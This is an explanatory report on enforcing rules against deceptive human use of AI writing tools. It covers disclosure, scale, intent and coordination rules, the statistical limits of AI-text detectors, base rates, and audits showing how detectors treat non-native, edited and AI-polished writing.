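# Enforcing rules against deceptive AI use without punishing honest use

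## Acceptable help, deception and the four tests that rules use

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, schools, journals, employers and online platforms have written rules against the deceptive use of artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these rules allow honest use, such as a student asking a chatbot to explain a theorem or a scientist having one edit her English. The rules are hard to enforce because the people applying them often see only the finished work, and honest and dishonest work can look the same.

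Two students hand in equally polished essays. One wrote her own draft and had a chatbot correct the grammar, as her course allows. The other promised in writing not to use AI, then had a chatbot write the essay and put his name on it. Her essay is AI-assisted, meaning that a person made it and used AI for part of the work, such as editing, translation or research. His is AI-generated, meaning that an AI system wrote most or all of it, whatever he did before or after.

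The distinction between AI-assisted and AI-generated work doesn't reliably separate honest use from dishonest use. Grammar correction that is acceptable elsewhere gives a false picture of a candidate's ability in an English-language exam, where the examiner is marking grammar. A shopkeeper who has a chatbot write the description of a kettle deceives nobody as long as the description is true, because buyers aren't judging his prose.

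### What a reader may infer

Readers draw conclusions about an author from a text, and which conclusions are fair depends on the setting. An examiner infers skill from an exam script, and a family infers from a letter of condolence that somebody made an effort. A customer who reads a product review infers that a real buyer wrote it. A council that receives two hundred letters against a bypass infers that they express two hundred independent opinions. AI use is deceptive when it makes such an inference false and the reader has no way of knowing.

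An agreement can settle whether a use of AI is acceptable before anyone argues about inferences. Prohibited use means AI use that the rule in force forbids, and rules vary so much that the same use can be routine at one college and misconduct at another. In Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits*, 42 per cent of US college students reported that their school discourages AI, 11 per cent that it prohibits AI altogether, 35 per cent that it encourages AI within limits, and 7 per cent that it encourages AI without limits.

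Without an agreement, readers and writers tend to disagree about what the writer should disclose. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave 727 people short descriptions of reading and writing situations and asked whether the writer needed to disclose AI use. Readers said yes more often than writers did. People also wanted disclosure more when the writer could not have produced the text alone, and when AI text went straight into the final version. When the writer let the AI lead, readers were more inclined to want disclosure but writers were less so, which is a problem for any rule that relies on writers to disclose voluntarily.

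Fang and colleagues expected answers to depend on whether a text served to evaluate its writer, to inform or to entertain, but found no overall difference. That does not fit easily with the idea that acceptability depends on setting. Yet *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found that readers reacted worst to AI authorship in emotional or relational writing, where they expected sincerity. Both findings can be true, since people may want to know about AI use in every setting but mind it only in some.

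### Disclosure, scale, intent and coordination

Rules against deceptive AI use rely on four tests, alone or in combination. An enforcer can observe something different under each.

A disclosure rule requires people to state that they used AI, and how. For example, Amazon's *Content Guidelines* require authors who publish their own books through Kindle to declare AI-generated text, images and translations, but not AI-assisted work. Content counts as AI-generated if a tool created it, even if the author then made "substantial edits". It counts as AI-assisted if the author created it and used a tool to brainstorm, refine or check for errors. Under this rule, the student with the corrected grammar would not have to declare anything, but her classmate would. Amazon can see whether an author made a declaration, but this doesn't show whether the declaration is true. A book without one may come from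 an author who had nothing to declare or from one who lied.

A scale rule limits how much anyone may submit. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, an online archive where researchers post their papers, began limiting every submitter to two submissions a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced the cap as a stopgap because monthly submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363. Authors may still use AI as a research tool. Scale is the easiest of the four things to observe, since it takes only counting, but it shows little about honesty. A student who cheats on one essay would not reach any limit, while Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's cap also holds back researchers who do real science faster with AI. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the cap by having different co-authors submit.

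An intent rule judges conduct by its purpose. Google bars from its search results what it calls scaled content abuse, which means generating many pages "for the primary purpose of manipulating search rankings and not helping users". The policy applies whether a person or a machine wrote the pages. Enforcers almost never have direct evidence of intent, such as a confession or a leaked message, so they have to infer it from conduct. The policy's examples are therefore things a reviewer can look at, such as pages that add no value, text stitched together from other sites, and pages that make little sense but contain search keywords.

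Google's related rule on material that outsiders place on a well-ranked site shows how loosely purpose can be inferred. Google gives its human reviewers a list of factors, including whether the design matches the rest of the site, who claims authorship, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. No single factor is necessary or sufficient. This is probably a fair way to judge purpose, but site owners cannot know in advance whether a page breaks the rule.

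Coordination means several accounts or agents acting together while appearing to be independent. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy covers networks of inauthentic accounts, pages and groups that the same person or people control and use to deceive Meta or its users or to evade enforcement. The policy applies regardless of content or ideology. A platform can look for signs of common control, such as accounts that share a device or post in lockstep, without deciding who or what wrote the posts. However, similar behaviour is weak evidence on its own. Members of a residents' association who all post the same letter deceive nobody if they use their own names. If a network has taken over a group of real people, Meta may remove the operators and let the others stay.

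Little of this helps a school that has two essays to judge. A single essay doesn't involve use at scale, its author may have nobody to coordinate with, and a student who has broken a promise not to use AI is unlikely to disclose it. The school can ask for a process record (drafts, version history or notes that show how the student made the essay). Without one, it has only the text, which is why detectors are appealing.

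### How a detector works

A detector is software that scores a text by how much it resembles AI output. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do) describes a method many detectors use, which is to measure how predictable the wording is. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. After "the committee reached a", for example, "decision" is likely and "bruise" is not. A detector can run the same estimates on a finished text. Consistently likely words raise the score, and varied or surprising wording lowers it. Someone then chooses a cut-off, and the detector flags every text that scores above it.

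The score measures only how closely a text resembles machine writing. It doesn't show who typed the words or what that person had promised. People who write plainly, or carefully in a second language, may produce text that looks more like a machine's, so the score may wrongly flag them more often than others.

The flag rate is the share of texts that a detector marks as AI, rightly or wrongly. Turnitin makes software that universities use to check student work. Its *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026) reports that the software flagged 19.4 per cent of 33 million US submissions from October 2025 to April 2026 as more than 80 per cent AI writing. The equivalent rates were 9.8 per cent in the UK and 10.2 per cent in Australia.

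These numbers depend heavily on the cut-off. If any AI writing counts, the Australian rate for the same months rises to 53.6 per cent, according to an article by Amara Atif and Meena Jha republished by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) gives about half for the United States. The software version also matters. In February, Turnitin (2026) reported that about 15 per cent of essays had scored above 80 per cent since October 2025, against 3 per cent at the detector's launch in April 2023. The later figure comes from a newer version of the detector, so the rise could reflect a change in students, in the software or in both.

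A false positive is a human-written text that a detector marks as AI, and the false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts marked this way. This rate can't be calculated from the share of all essays flagged, because nobody knows which of the flagged essays people wrote themselves. Researchers therefore run the detector on a negative control, a set of texts they know to be human-written, usually because the texts predate ChatGPT's release, and count every flag as a false positive.

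An enforcer also needs to know the base rate, which is how common prohibited use is among the people being checked. When the base rate is low, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if it rarely errs.

### Two ways to accuse an honest person

Suppose a detector flags the essay whose grammar the chatbot corrected. The corrections may have been trivial, and the detector may have mistaken the student's own careful style for AI writing. Or it may have picked up phrasing that did come from the chatbot. In that case the detector is right, but the student has still broken no rule, and anyone who accuses her makes a different mistake by treating permitted AI use as prohibited. Atif and Jha make this point about the Australian figures in the UTS article, noting that a high score may reflect AI use that the student disclosed.

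Either mistake can lead to a wrongful finding, in which an institution decides that a person broke a rule she did not break. Better software would mislabel fewer human texts as AI, but it would not help people whose permitted AI use it correctly detects. It might even hurt them, since a more sensitive detector would catch more of them. A false-positive rate therefore understates the danger to honest people wherever the rules permit some AI use. Only a clear rule and an inquiry into what the person did can protect those who used AI as permitted.

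Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, found that 42 per cent of UK undergraduates gave the risk of being accused of cheating as a reason to use AI less, down from 53 per cent a year earlier. Some said they avoided certain words in essays in case they triggered a detector. One respondent had never used AI to write an assignment but still worried constantly about detection.

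### How common AI use is

That survey, published by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025. It found that 94 per cent use generative AI to help with assessed work, up from 89 per cent in 2025 and just over half in 2024. Most of this help falls short of ghostwriting, and the most common uses were explaining concepts (61 per cent) and summarising articles (49 per cent). A quarter of students had edited AI-generated text and then included it in their work. Twelve per cent had included such text directly, up from 8 per cent in 2025 and 3 per cent in 2024.

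None of these figures measures how common prohibited use is. The question covered anything a student had ever done, so the 12 per cent is a share of students, not of essays. Some courses now require AI, and others would forbid the edited text as well as the pasted text. Students also disagree about what is acceptable. Stephenson and Armstrong found that 15 per cent consider it acceptable to include AI text directly, slightly more than the share who have done it, so some of those who paste may believe they are within the rules.

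Gallup found that 57 per cent of students in the United States use AI for coursework at least weekly. *Most College Students Use AI, Even as Institutions Lag on Clear Policies* (Price, 2026) reports from the same survey that 13 per cent never do. Misuse is much harder to measure. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) reports on a national sample of 1,003 students, which Dartmouth (2026) dates to September. Eight per cent admitted to copying and pasting AI text with little editing, while 50 per cent said their peers do it. For drafting essays, the figures were 23 and 54 per cent, according to *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do* (Whitford, 2026).

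Some students are surely hiding their own cheating. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon also suggest that students may overestimate how often their peers cheat, or may report the worst thing they have seen anyone do. The last explanation is plausible because, if 8 per cent of students paste in AI output, someone who knows the habits of eight randomly chosen classmates has about an even chance of knowing at least one who does. But it doesn't explain why students' reports about themselves and their peers are so similar for some harmless uses. For example, 61 per cent say they use AI to explain difficult concepts, and 58 per cent say their peers do. An enforcer who wants to know how common cheating is therefore has a low figure from what students say about themselves and a high one from what they say about their peers, with no good way to choose between them. Lax enforcement can also harm students. In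 the same sample, 70 per cent said that AI had made take-home work unfair, and 39 per cent felt they had to use AI because their peers did.

### The kinds of evidence

Evidence on how often rules catch the wrong person comes from several kinds of research and records. Mathematical results limit what any software can establish about an author from the finished text alone. In controlled tests, researchers run detectors on texts whose origin they know, and in experiments they measure how people treat someone who admits to using AI. Auditors compare what authors declared with the signs of AI in what they published. Conferences, universities and courts also have records of the people they punished or cleared. Those records come closest to showing wrongful findings directly, but they are selective, since a student who quietly accepts a penalty never appears in a court ruling.

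Hiring data and platform records add evidence from settings where one person or program can send hundreds of applications or posts. Enforcers there may face an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as filling in forms with little step-by-step direction. The question is then whether anyone can tell that it is an agent and identify its principal, the person or organisation it acts for.

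## What a finished text can prove about its author

A teacher who has only a finished essay must infer from the words how they were produced. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) contrasts this with Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden respondent and tries to work out whether it is a person or a machine. The interrogator can follow up a strange answer with another question, while the teacher can only reread the essay. Many essays could have come from either a student or a chatbot.

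### The overlap between human and AI writing

Schnell considers two probability distributions over all possible essays. One gives the probability that a human writer produces each essay, and the other gives the probability that an AI system does. The total variation distance measures how much the distributions differ. It is half the sum, over all essays, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. The distance ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when no essay could come from both.

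To keep the sums small, suppose that only three essays could exist.

| Essay | Chance that a human writes it | Chance that an AI writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20% | 50% |
| Middling | 30% | 30% |
| Odd | 50% | 20% |

The gaps are 30, 0 and 30 percentage points, so the distance is half of 60 points, or 0.3.

A detector amounts to a list of essays to flag. Its catch rate, the share of AI essays it flags, is the sum of the AI probabilities on its list. Its false-positive rate is the sum of the human probabilities. Adding an essay to the list therefore changes the difference between the two rates by that essay's AI probability minus its human probability. The difference is largest when the detector flags every essay that an AI is more likely to write and no others. Since each lottery adds up to 100 per cent, the positive and negative gaps cancel out, and the positive ones make up exactly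 half the total. That half is the total variation distance, so for any detector:

catch rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

In the example, the best list contains only the plain essay. It catches 50 per cent of AI essays and wrongly flags 20 per cent of human ones, a difference of 0.3.

The share of AI essays a detector catches can exceed the share of human essays it wrongly flags by at most the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, which measures from 0 to 1 how much their probability distributions differ. This inequality is standard in statistics, and *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) applied it to AI detection. If the distance is 0.3 and a school tolerates a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, no detector can catch more than 31 per cent of AI essays. To catch 90 per cent at the same false-positive rate,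 the distance must be at least 0.89.

Even the best detector may catch far fewer AI essays than the inequality allows. With the three essays above, a detector limited to 1 per cent false positives can flag only one in twenty plain essays, chosen at random. It then catches 2.5 per cent of AI essays, well below the inequality's limit of 31 per cent.

Schnell states the limit in terms of average error. If AI writes half of all essays, the lowest error rate any detector can achieve is (1 − distance) / 2. At a distance of 0.3, that is 35 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

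None of this shows that present detectors are bad. The 0.3 is only an assumption, and nobody can calculate the true distance because there are too many possible essays. Sadasivan and colleagues expect this distance to shrink as models get better at imitating people. In their rough estimates for GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019, the larger versions wrote text closer to human writing. But companies don't train chatbots to write like the average student, so newer chatbots may still be easy to recognise.

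By the same inequality, a detector's success in a test shows that the distance there was large. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on reviews of scientific papers. One commercial detector caught 98 per cent of the fully AI-generated reviews and flagged none of the human ones. Sampling error aside, the distance between those two sets of reviews was therefore at least about 0.98. The detector may have been trained on some of the human reviews, so this result may overstate its accuracy.

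### Longer and shorter texts

The limit depends on how much text the detector analyzes. Suppose each writer in the three-essay example hands in two essays, either both their own or both from an AI. The same calculation for every possible pair gives a distance of 0.39 instead of 0.3. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the best detector catches about 6 per cent of AI users instead of 2.5 per cent.

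In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) proved that if human and AI writing differ at all, the distance between them approaches 1 as the number of independent samples grows. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the original distance, so halving that distance quadruples the number. They conclude that detection is nearly always possible with enough text.

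Sentences in a student's essay are not independent evidence of who wrote it. If one sentence of an honest essay looks machine-like because the author writes plainly, the next probably will too, so it adds little evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues allow for such dependence and find that detectors then need more text. Sadasivan and colleagues object that a teacher can't reasonably ask a student to write several essays for one assignment. A platform can gather much more evidence if it can examine thousands of posts from one account. Saha and colleagues raise a similar doubt about independence in the case of a conference that counted how many passages of each paper a detector flagged, since one author's style could trigger many of the flags.

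Short texts create a further problem if the enforcer uses a cut-off chosen for long ones. Many detectors average a score over all the words, and averages over fewer words vary more, just as the share of heads usually strays further from half in ten coin tosses than in a thousand. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) calculates that if a cut-off wrongly flags 1 per cent of human texts at one length, it will flag about 12 per cent at a quarter of that length, because the scores spread twice as widely. This assumes the average human score stays the same at every length. For two of the three detectors tested, it didn't, and short texts produced fewer false positives than intended, but the detectors also caught very little AI text.

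### Writers who resemble a machine

Schnell warns that no single probability distribution describes all human writing, since a novelist writes differently from a scientist working in a second language. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, therefore gives each student a separate distribution and applies the inequality to each one.

If a student's writing is at a distance of 0.05 from AI output, a detector that catches 80 per cent of AI essays must also flag at least 75 per cent of the essays she writes herself. If a tenth of students write as she does, the overall false-positive rate is at least 7.5 per cent, even if the detector never wrongly flags anyone else. Limiting the false-positive rate to 1 per cent for every student would mean the detector could catch at most 6 per cent of AI essays.

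Garland acknowledges that these numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured how many students write that much like a machine. Garland finds them plausible because detectors in 2023 flagged most of a set of essays by non-native English writers. This is weak evidence, since a crude detector may flag writing that a better one could tell apart from AI output. Schnell cites detectors, built for a single standardised exam, that separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native speakers.

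Garland's argument shows that a detector with a low average error rate can still have a very high one for some students. Garland also expects more overlap when everyone must summarise the same article in 500 words than when students write about their own experience. A university could check this by running the detector on human-written work from each group of students and each type of task.

### From a flag to an accusation

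To estimate how likely it is that a flagged student broke the rules, a teacher needs to know what share of students break them, as well as the detector's error rates.

If 1 per cent of 1,000 essays involve prohibited AI use, a detector that catches 80 per cent of such use will flag 8 of those 10 essays. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it will also flag about 10 of the other 990, so more than half of the flagged writers are innocent. This calculation assumes for now that students who keep to the rules use no AI at all.

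| Essays with prohibited use | Correctly flagged | Innocent writers flagged | Innocent share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 8 | 9.9 | 55% |
| 100 (10%) | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| 500 (50%) | 400 | 5 | 1% |

In every row, an honest student has the same 1 in 100 chance of being flagged for each essay. The rows differ in how many guilty students the detector also flags. Schnell makes the same point with a detector that is right about 95 per cent of AI essays and 95 per cent of human ones. Only 16 per cent of its flags are correct when 1 per cent of essays come from AI, compared with 95 per cent when half do.

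If a detector wrongly flags about 1% of honest essays and its errors are independent, an honest student who submits 40 essays during her degree has about a one in three chance of being flagged at least once. If the errors depend on writing style instead, most honest students will never be flagged and a few will be flagged repeatedly, which a teacher could easily mistake for a habit of cheating.

It's hard to know which row of the table describes a real university. In the HEPI survey, 12 per cent of the UK undergraduates had put AI text directly into assessed work. Suppose each of them did so in one essay out of ten, and the rules forbade it every time. The base rate would then be 1.2 per cent, and about half of this detector's flags would be wrong.

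A score such as "98% AI-generated" doesn't solve the problem. Schnell points out that it could be the share of sentences that look like AI writing, a ranking against other texts, or a raw score converted to a percentage. It can be the probability that AI wrote the essay only if the detector's designers assumed a base rate. If they assumed that half of all essays come from AI, the score will be far too high for a class in which hardly anyone uses AI.

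Multiplying an error rate by a number of essays gives a sense of scale, but people sometimes mistake the result for a count of real cases. In the best-known example, *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023), Vanderbilt University applied Turnitin's claimed false-positive rate of 1 per cent to the 75,000 papers it had submitted to the company in 2022. It calculated that about 750 papers "could have been incorrectly labeled" if the detector had existed then. Turnitin didn't release the detector until April 2023, so the 750 is a hypothetical figure based on the company's own error rate.

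Two years later, GradPilot's *The 15% of AI Text Turnitin Can't Catch* (2025) described the 750 as students whom Turnitin had wrongly flagged. The figure was Vanderbilt's estimate of the number of papers, not a measured count of students. A measurement requires a negative control, such as text written before ChatGPT. Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023) reports that Turnitin ran its detector on 800,000 such samples.

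### When the rules permit some AI use

So far, we have assumed that students who follow the rules use no AI. The results change if many of them use it with permission. This table again covers 1,000 essays, but under a rule that permits AI editing and prohibits AI writing. All its numbers are invented.

| What the student did | Essays | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited AI writing | 50 | 80% | 40 |
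| Permitted AI editing | 500 | 5% | 25 |
| No AI | 450 | 0.1% | 0.45 |

The detector flags about 65 writers, of whom about 25, or 39 per cent, broke no rule. Its maker can still truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, because that rate covers only texts written without AI. A dean who applied that rate to all 950 rule-abiding students would expect the detector to flag about one innocent person. Even if the detector never flagged a text written without AI, 38 per cent of the flagged writers would still be innocent.

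Saha and colleagues measured how often this kind of error happens. Some scientific conferences let reviewers polish their reviews with AI but not generate them. The researchers took reviews from 2017 or earlier and had language models improve the grammar, flow and clarity without changing the content. Two commercial detectors labelled 3.1 and 3.4 per cent of the polished reviews as AI, compared with 0 and 1 per cent of the unpolished ones. If 3.1 per cent replaced the invented 5 per cent in the table, about 29 per cent of the flagged writers would be innocent.

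Corrections like those made by the grammar checker Grammarly caused few such errors. But when the researchers gave the model the paper under review, or left out the instruction to preserve the content, it sometimes added points of its own and the detectors flagged the result more often. Some of those flags would be correct, because the review broke the rules, though the reviewer might have thought he was only asking for better prose.

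Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences can't currently enforce a rule that lets reviewers polish their reviews with AI but not generate them. That seems right if a detector's label is the only evidence, but it's less clear if the label only prompts an editor to ask the reviewer what happened.

Another response is to train detectors to recognise edited text as a separate category. *SnapJudge*, a 2026 paper on detecting AI in scientific writing, describes detectors that sort text into human-written, AI-polished and AI-generated. *SnapJudge* trained them on about 71,000 polished passages because its earlier two-category detectors couldn't separate polished human text from generated text. This could spare many people who used AI only for editing, but someone would still have to check whether the rule in force allowed the edit.

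### Classifying, attributing and certifying

Schnell distinguishes three tasks that people often confuse in AI detection. Classifying a text means deciding whether it looks more like human or AI writing. Attributing it means working out what process produced it, and certifying authorship means establishing that a particular person wrote it under particular conditions. A detector can classify a text, and it may also provide evidence for attribution if its makers have tested it on similar writing. It can't certify authorship, because the text contains no record of who wrote it.

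Even certifying that a student is the author of her essay wouldn't settle whether she obeyed the rules, because she might be its author in every ordinary sense and still have used forbidden help.

Schnell's own paper is hard to label as human or AI. He chose the question and the audience, and one of OpenAI's models suggested structures, found literature and drafted passages. He then corrected the mathematics and rewrote most of the sections, sometimes asking a model to edit the language. A detector might flag the paper or pass it, but neither result would show how it was written. For that, readers have to trust Schnell's description.

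An enforcer who can't settle a case from the text alone needs other evidence. An AI company can build a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, into its chatbot's output to make it easier to distinguish from human text. A student can keep a record of how she wrote her essay. A teacher can also ask her questions, as Turing's interrogator did, such as why she chose a particular example or whether her argument still holds if one assumption changes. Her answers won't prove who typed the essay, and nerves may count against her, but they will give the teacher some idea of whether she understands it, which may be what the assignment was meant to test.

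## Controlled tests of AI detectors

Testing a detector on texts of known origin shows how well one version of it performs on one kind of text. People who disagree about detectors are often citing results from different tools, years and kinds of writing.

### Essays by non-native speakers

In the best-known test, from 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English-proficiency exam. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 per cent of the essays on average, as Schnell recounts. Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. The same tools were far more accurate on essays by US pupils writing in their first language, according to Do.

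Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the average rate at which detectors flagged them as AI-written fell to 11.6 per cent. The drop makes sense if the detectors were mainly measuring how predictable the wording was, because ChatGPT had replaced some common words with rarer ones.

The 61.3 per cent figure, which is still cited, doesn't describe the better tools of 2026. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, on 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy, each containing five essays. GPTZero flagged virtually none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much influence. The false-positive rate was no higher for international applicants, or for those who had taken TOEFL or a similar test. Isley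 and colleagues counted only essays that GPTZero labelled "AI written" with high confidence, so a user who also acted on less confident results might see more false positives.

By 2025, GPTZero was flagging at least one essay from 69.3 per cent of international applicants and 38.6 per cent of domestic ones. Judging by the earlier essays, the likelier explanation is that international applicants used AI more. Without that comparison, the gap would look like a repeat of the bias seen in 2023.

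The 2025 figure across all applicants was 56 per cent, although the programme forbade any use of generative AI and made applicants sign a statement to that effect. When prohibited use is this common, few of a good detector's flags will be wrong. A total ban also prevents flags on permitted AI editing, but only by forbidding such editing.

### Audits of commercial detectors

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas audited three commercial detectors and a free one built on RoBERTa, an older language model. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, customer reviews and CVs, and had each of four AI models write a counterpart to every passage. Because the detectors score each text from 0 to 1, the economists could also test how the results changed with the cut-off for labelling a text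 AI-written.

| Detector | Human text flagged at cut-off 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 | AI text missed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.10% | 0% | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.27% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 2.7–37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 97.7% | 95.0% | 89.9% | 0.5–1.8% |

The last column gives ranges because results varied with the AI model that wrote the text. RoBERTa misses little AI writing only because it flags nearly everything. GPTZero's false-positive rate stays the same across the table because none of the human passages scored between 0.1 and 0.9, so raising the cut-off within that range would not prevent any false accusations.

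Jabarian and Imas recommend that an institution first choose the false-positive rate it can tolerate, which they call a policy cap, and then set the detector's cut-off to meet it. With a cap of 0.5 per cent, Pangram was the only detector that met the cap without missing much more AI text. They set and tested the cut-offs on the same passages, which makes every tool look better than it would on new ones. A university using this method would do better to set its cut-off on some of its own old essays and check it on others.

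A detector that made no errors in 1,992 passages could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.15 per cent. On passages of under 50 words, error rates rose to as much as 2.5 per cent for Pangram and 3.3 per cent for GPTZero, both on restaurant reviews.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested newer versions of the same three commercial tools in June 2026. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words, written before ChatGPT's release by 99 established bloggers, short-story writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. When AI models wrote from a simple prompt, no detector missed more than 2 of 297 passages. When the models imitated a particular author's style, Pangram missed 10 per cent, GPTZero 11 per cent and Originality.ai 18 per cent. Imitations of scientific writing were the hardest to detect, and each detector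 missed about a quarter of them or slightly more.

If false positives depend on an author's style, the strength of a test depends on how many authors it includes, and Epoch AI's had 99. Finding no false positives among 99 authors cannot rule out that a detector regularly misjudges as many as 3 in every 100 writers. Smaller tests agree with the two audits but provide weaker evidence. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 200 human texts from a public benchmark. Do cites a test that found no false positives among 160 genuine student assignments.

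According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, Pangram reports that version 4 of its detector wrongly flags about 1 in 24,000 English documents, based on a million samples of web text. No independent audit is large enough to confirm a rate that low. In its notes on version 3.3, Pangram also warns that the detector is more likely to make errors on lists, instruction manuals, templated writing and dense equations. Some coursework, such as lab reports, has these features.

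The evidence for the best detectors is still strong. Independent testers using different texts and versions of the software have found that Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 100 passages of ordinary human prose, and often none. A university that rejects these detectors because of the 61.3 per cent figure is relying on out-of-date evidence. But the two larger audits don't include student essays or human writing that AI has edited, and neither tests Turnitin, the software that checks many students' work.

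### The same manuscript before and after editing

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested how language editing affects AI detectors' scores by running 13 detectors on 135,389 documents before and after a native speaker edited them. Non-native speakers had sent the documents to Wordvice, an editing company, between 2018 and 2025. Because each document's author and content stayed the same, any change in its score had to come from the editing. Comparing essays by two groups of people can't show that language caused a difference in how often they were flagged, because the groups may also write about different things for different purposes.

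Wordvice's editors correct grammar, word choice and clarity. The company lets them use AI to check for mechanical errors but not to rewrite. These are the results for some of the detectors on the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT.

| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| BiScope | 1.9% | 1.3% |
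| LastDE+ | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| MAGE | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| RADAR | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| RoBERTa | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |

Editing by a native speaker cut MAGE's flag rate by more than half, but Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ flagged more documents after editing. This suggests that the detectors were not all simply mistaking non-native English for AI writing. It also means that scientists could not have relied on paid editing to avoid being flagged.

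With so many documents, even a trivial change in the average score is statistically significant. Only 7 of the 13 detectors had a change of at least 0.2 standard deviations, the usual minimum for a difference that matters in practice. Editing raised the scores of four of these detectors and lowered those of the other three. Heavier editing generally produced bigger changes. For example, MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 in the least edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 in the most edited fifth. But the amount of editing explained at most about 4 per cent of the variation in any detector's score changes.

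Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used a cut-off of 0.5 for all detectors. A detector that flags every document at that cut-off, as Log-rank did, may just need a different one. Its flag rate also can't rise after editing, so an unchanged rate doesn't show that editing had no effect.

None of the 13 detectors is a commercial product, and the free tools are a poor guide to the paid ones. RoBERTa flagged more than nine in ten human texts both here and in the Chicago audit, where the commercial detectors flagged fewer than one in a hundred. One of the three researchers works for Wordvice, which has an interest in how detectors treat edited text. The comparison does show that changes of style made without AI can raise or lower a detector's score. It doesn't show that current commercial detectors penalise non-native writers, and the admissions essays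 suggest that at least one of them does not.

Critics of detectors make a similar claim about neurodivergent writers, such as autistic or dyslexic people. None of the tests described here gives a separate error rate for them. The claim is plausible for a detector that treats repetitive or formulaic phrasing as a sign of AI. But the same reasoning about non-native writers was right for the detectors of 2023 and seems to be wrong for GPTZero now, so the claim needs to be tested. A university could do this using essays written before ChatGPT by students who had registered a diagnosis and agreed to take part.

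### Flags on recent research abstracts

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran the detectors Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts of research papers from before and after the arrival of chatbots. The sample had 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 336 from 2023 to 2025, in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither detector flagged any of the older abstracts. Pangram flagged 14.9 per cent of the recent ones and GPTZero 8.9 per cent.

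The abstracts are the originals that researchers published under their own names, but nobody knows how the researchers wrote them, and some surely used AI, so these figures are not false-positive rates. If Pangram wrongly flagged 14.9 per cent of human-written abstracts, it should have flagged about 46 of the older ones. Most of the recent flags therefore probably reflect real AI use, unless human academic prose has changed a good deal since 2015. Some of it may have, if researchers have picked up phrases from the AI text they read.

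The rates also varied by field. Pangram flagged 2.1 per cent of recent abstracts in chemistry and 26.6 per cent in theology. Karr and colleagues take this as evidence that detectors behave unevenly across disciplines, and they note that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary scored higher. However, they calculated that association on originals and AI rewrites together, so it doesn't show that using long words puts honest theologians at risk of being flagged. Neither detector flagged any of the older theology abstracts.

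The detectors may instead miss more AI text in the sciences. When Karr and colleagues had an AI model rewrite the recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 73.7 per cent of the rewrites in chemistry and 92.4 per cent in theology. That difference is much too small to explain a gap between 2.1 and 26.6 per cent. The simplest remaining explanation is that theologians use AI more in their abstracts, though the data can't confirm it. Even if they do, a flag wouldn't show misconduct if the journal allowed authors to use AI for editing or translation.

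### Human writing that AI has polished

The detectors' results look worst for honest users who use AI for permitted editing. Karr and colleagues asked the model Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of each abstract. People certainly wrote the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 64.4 per cent of their improved versions and GPTZero flagged 37.6 per cent.

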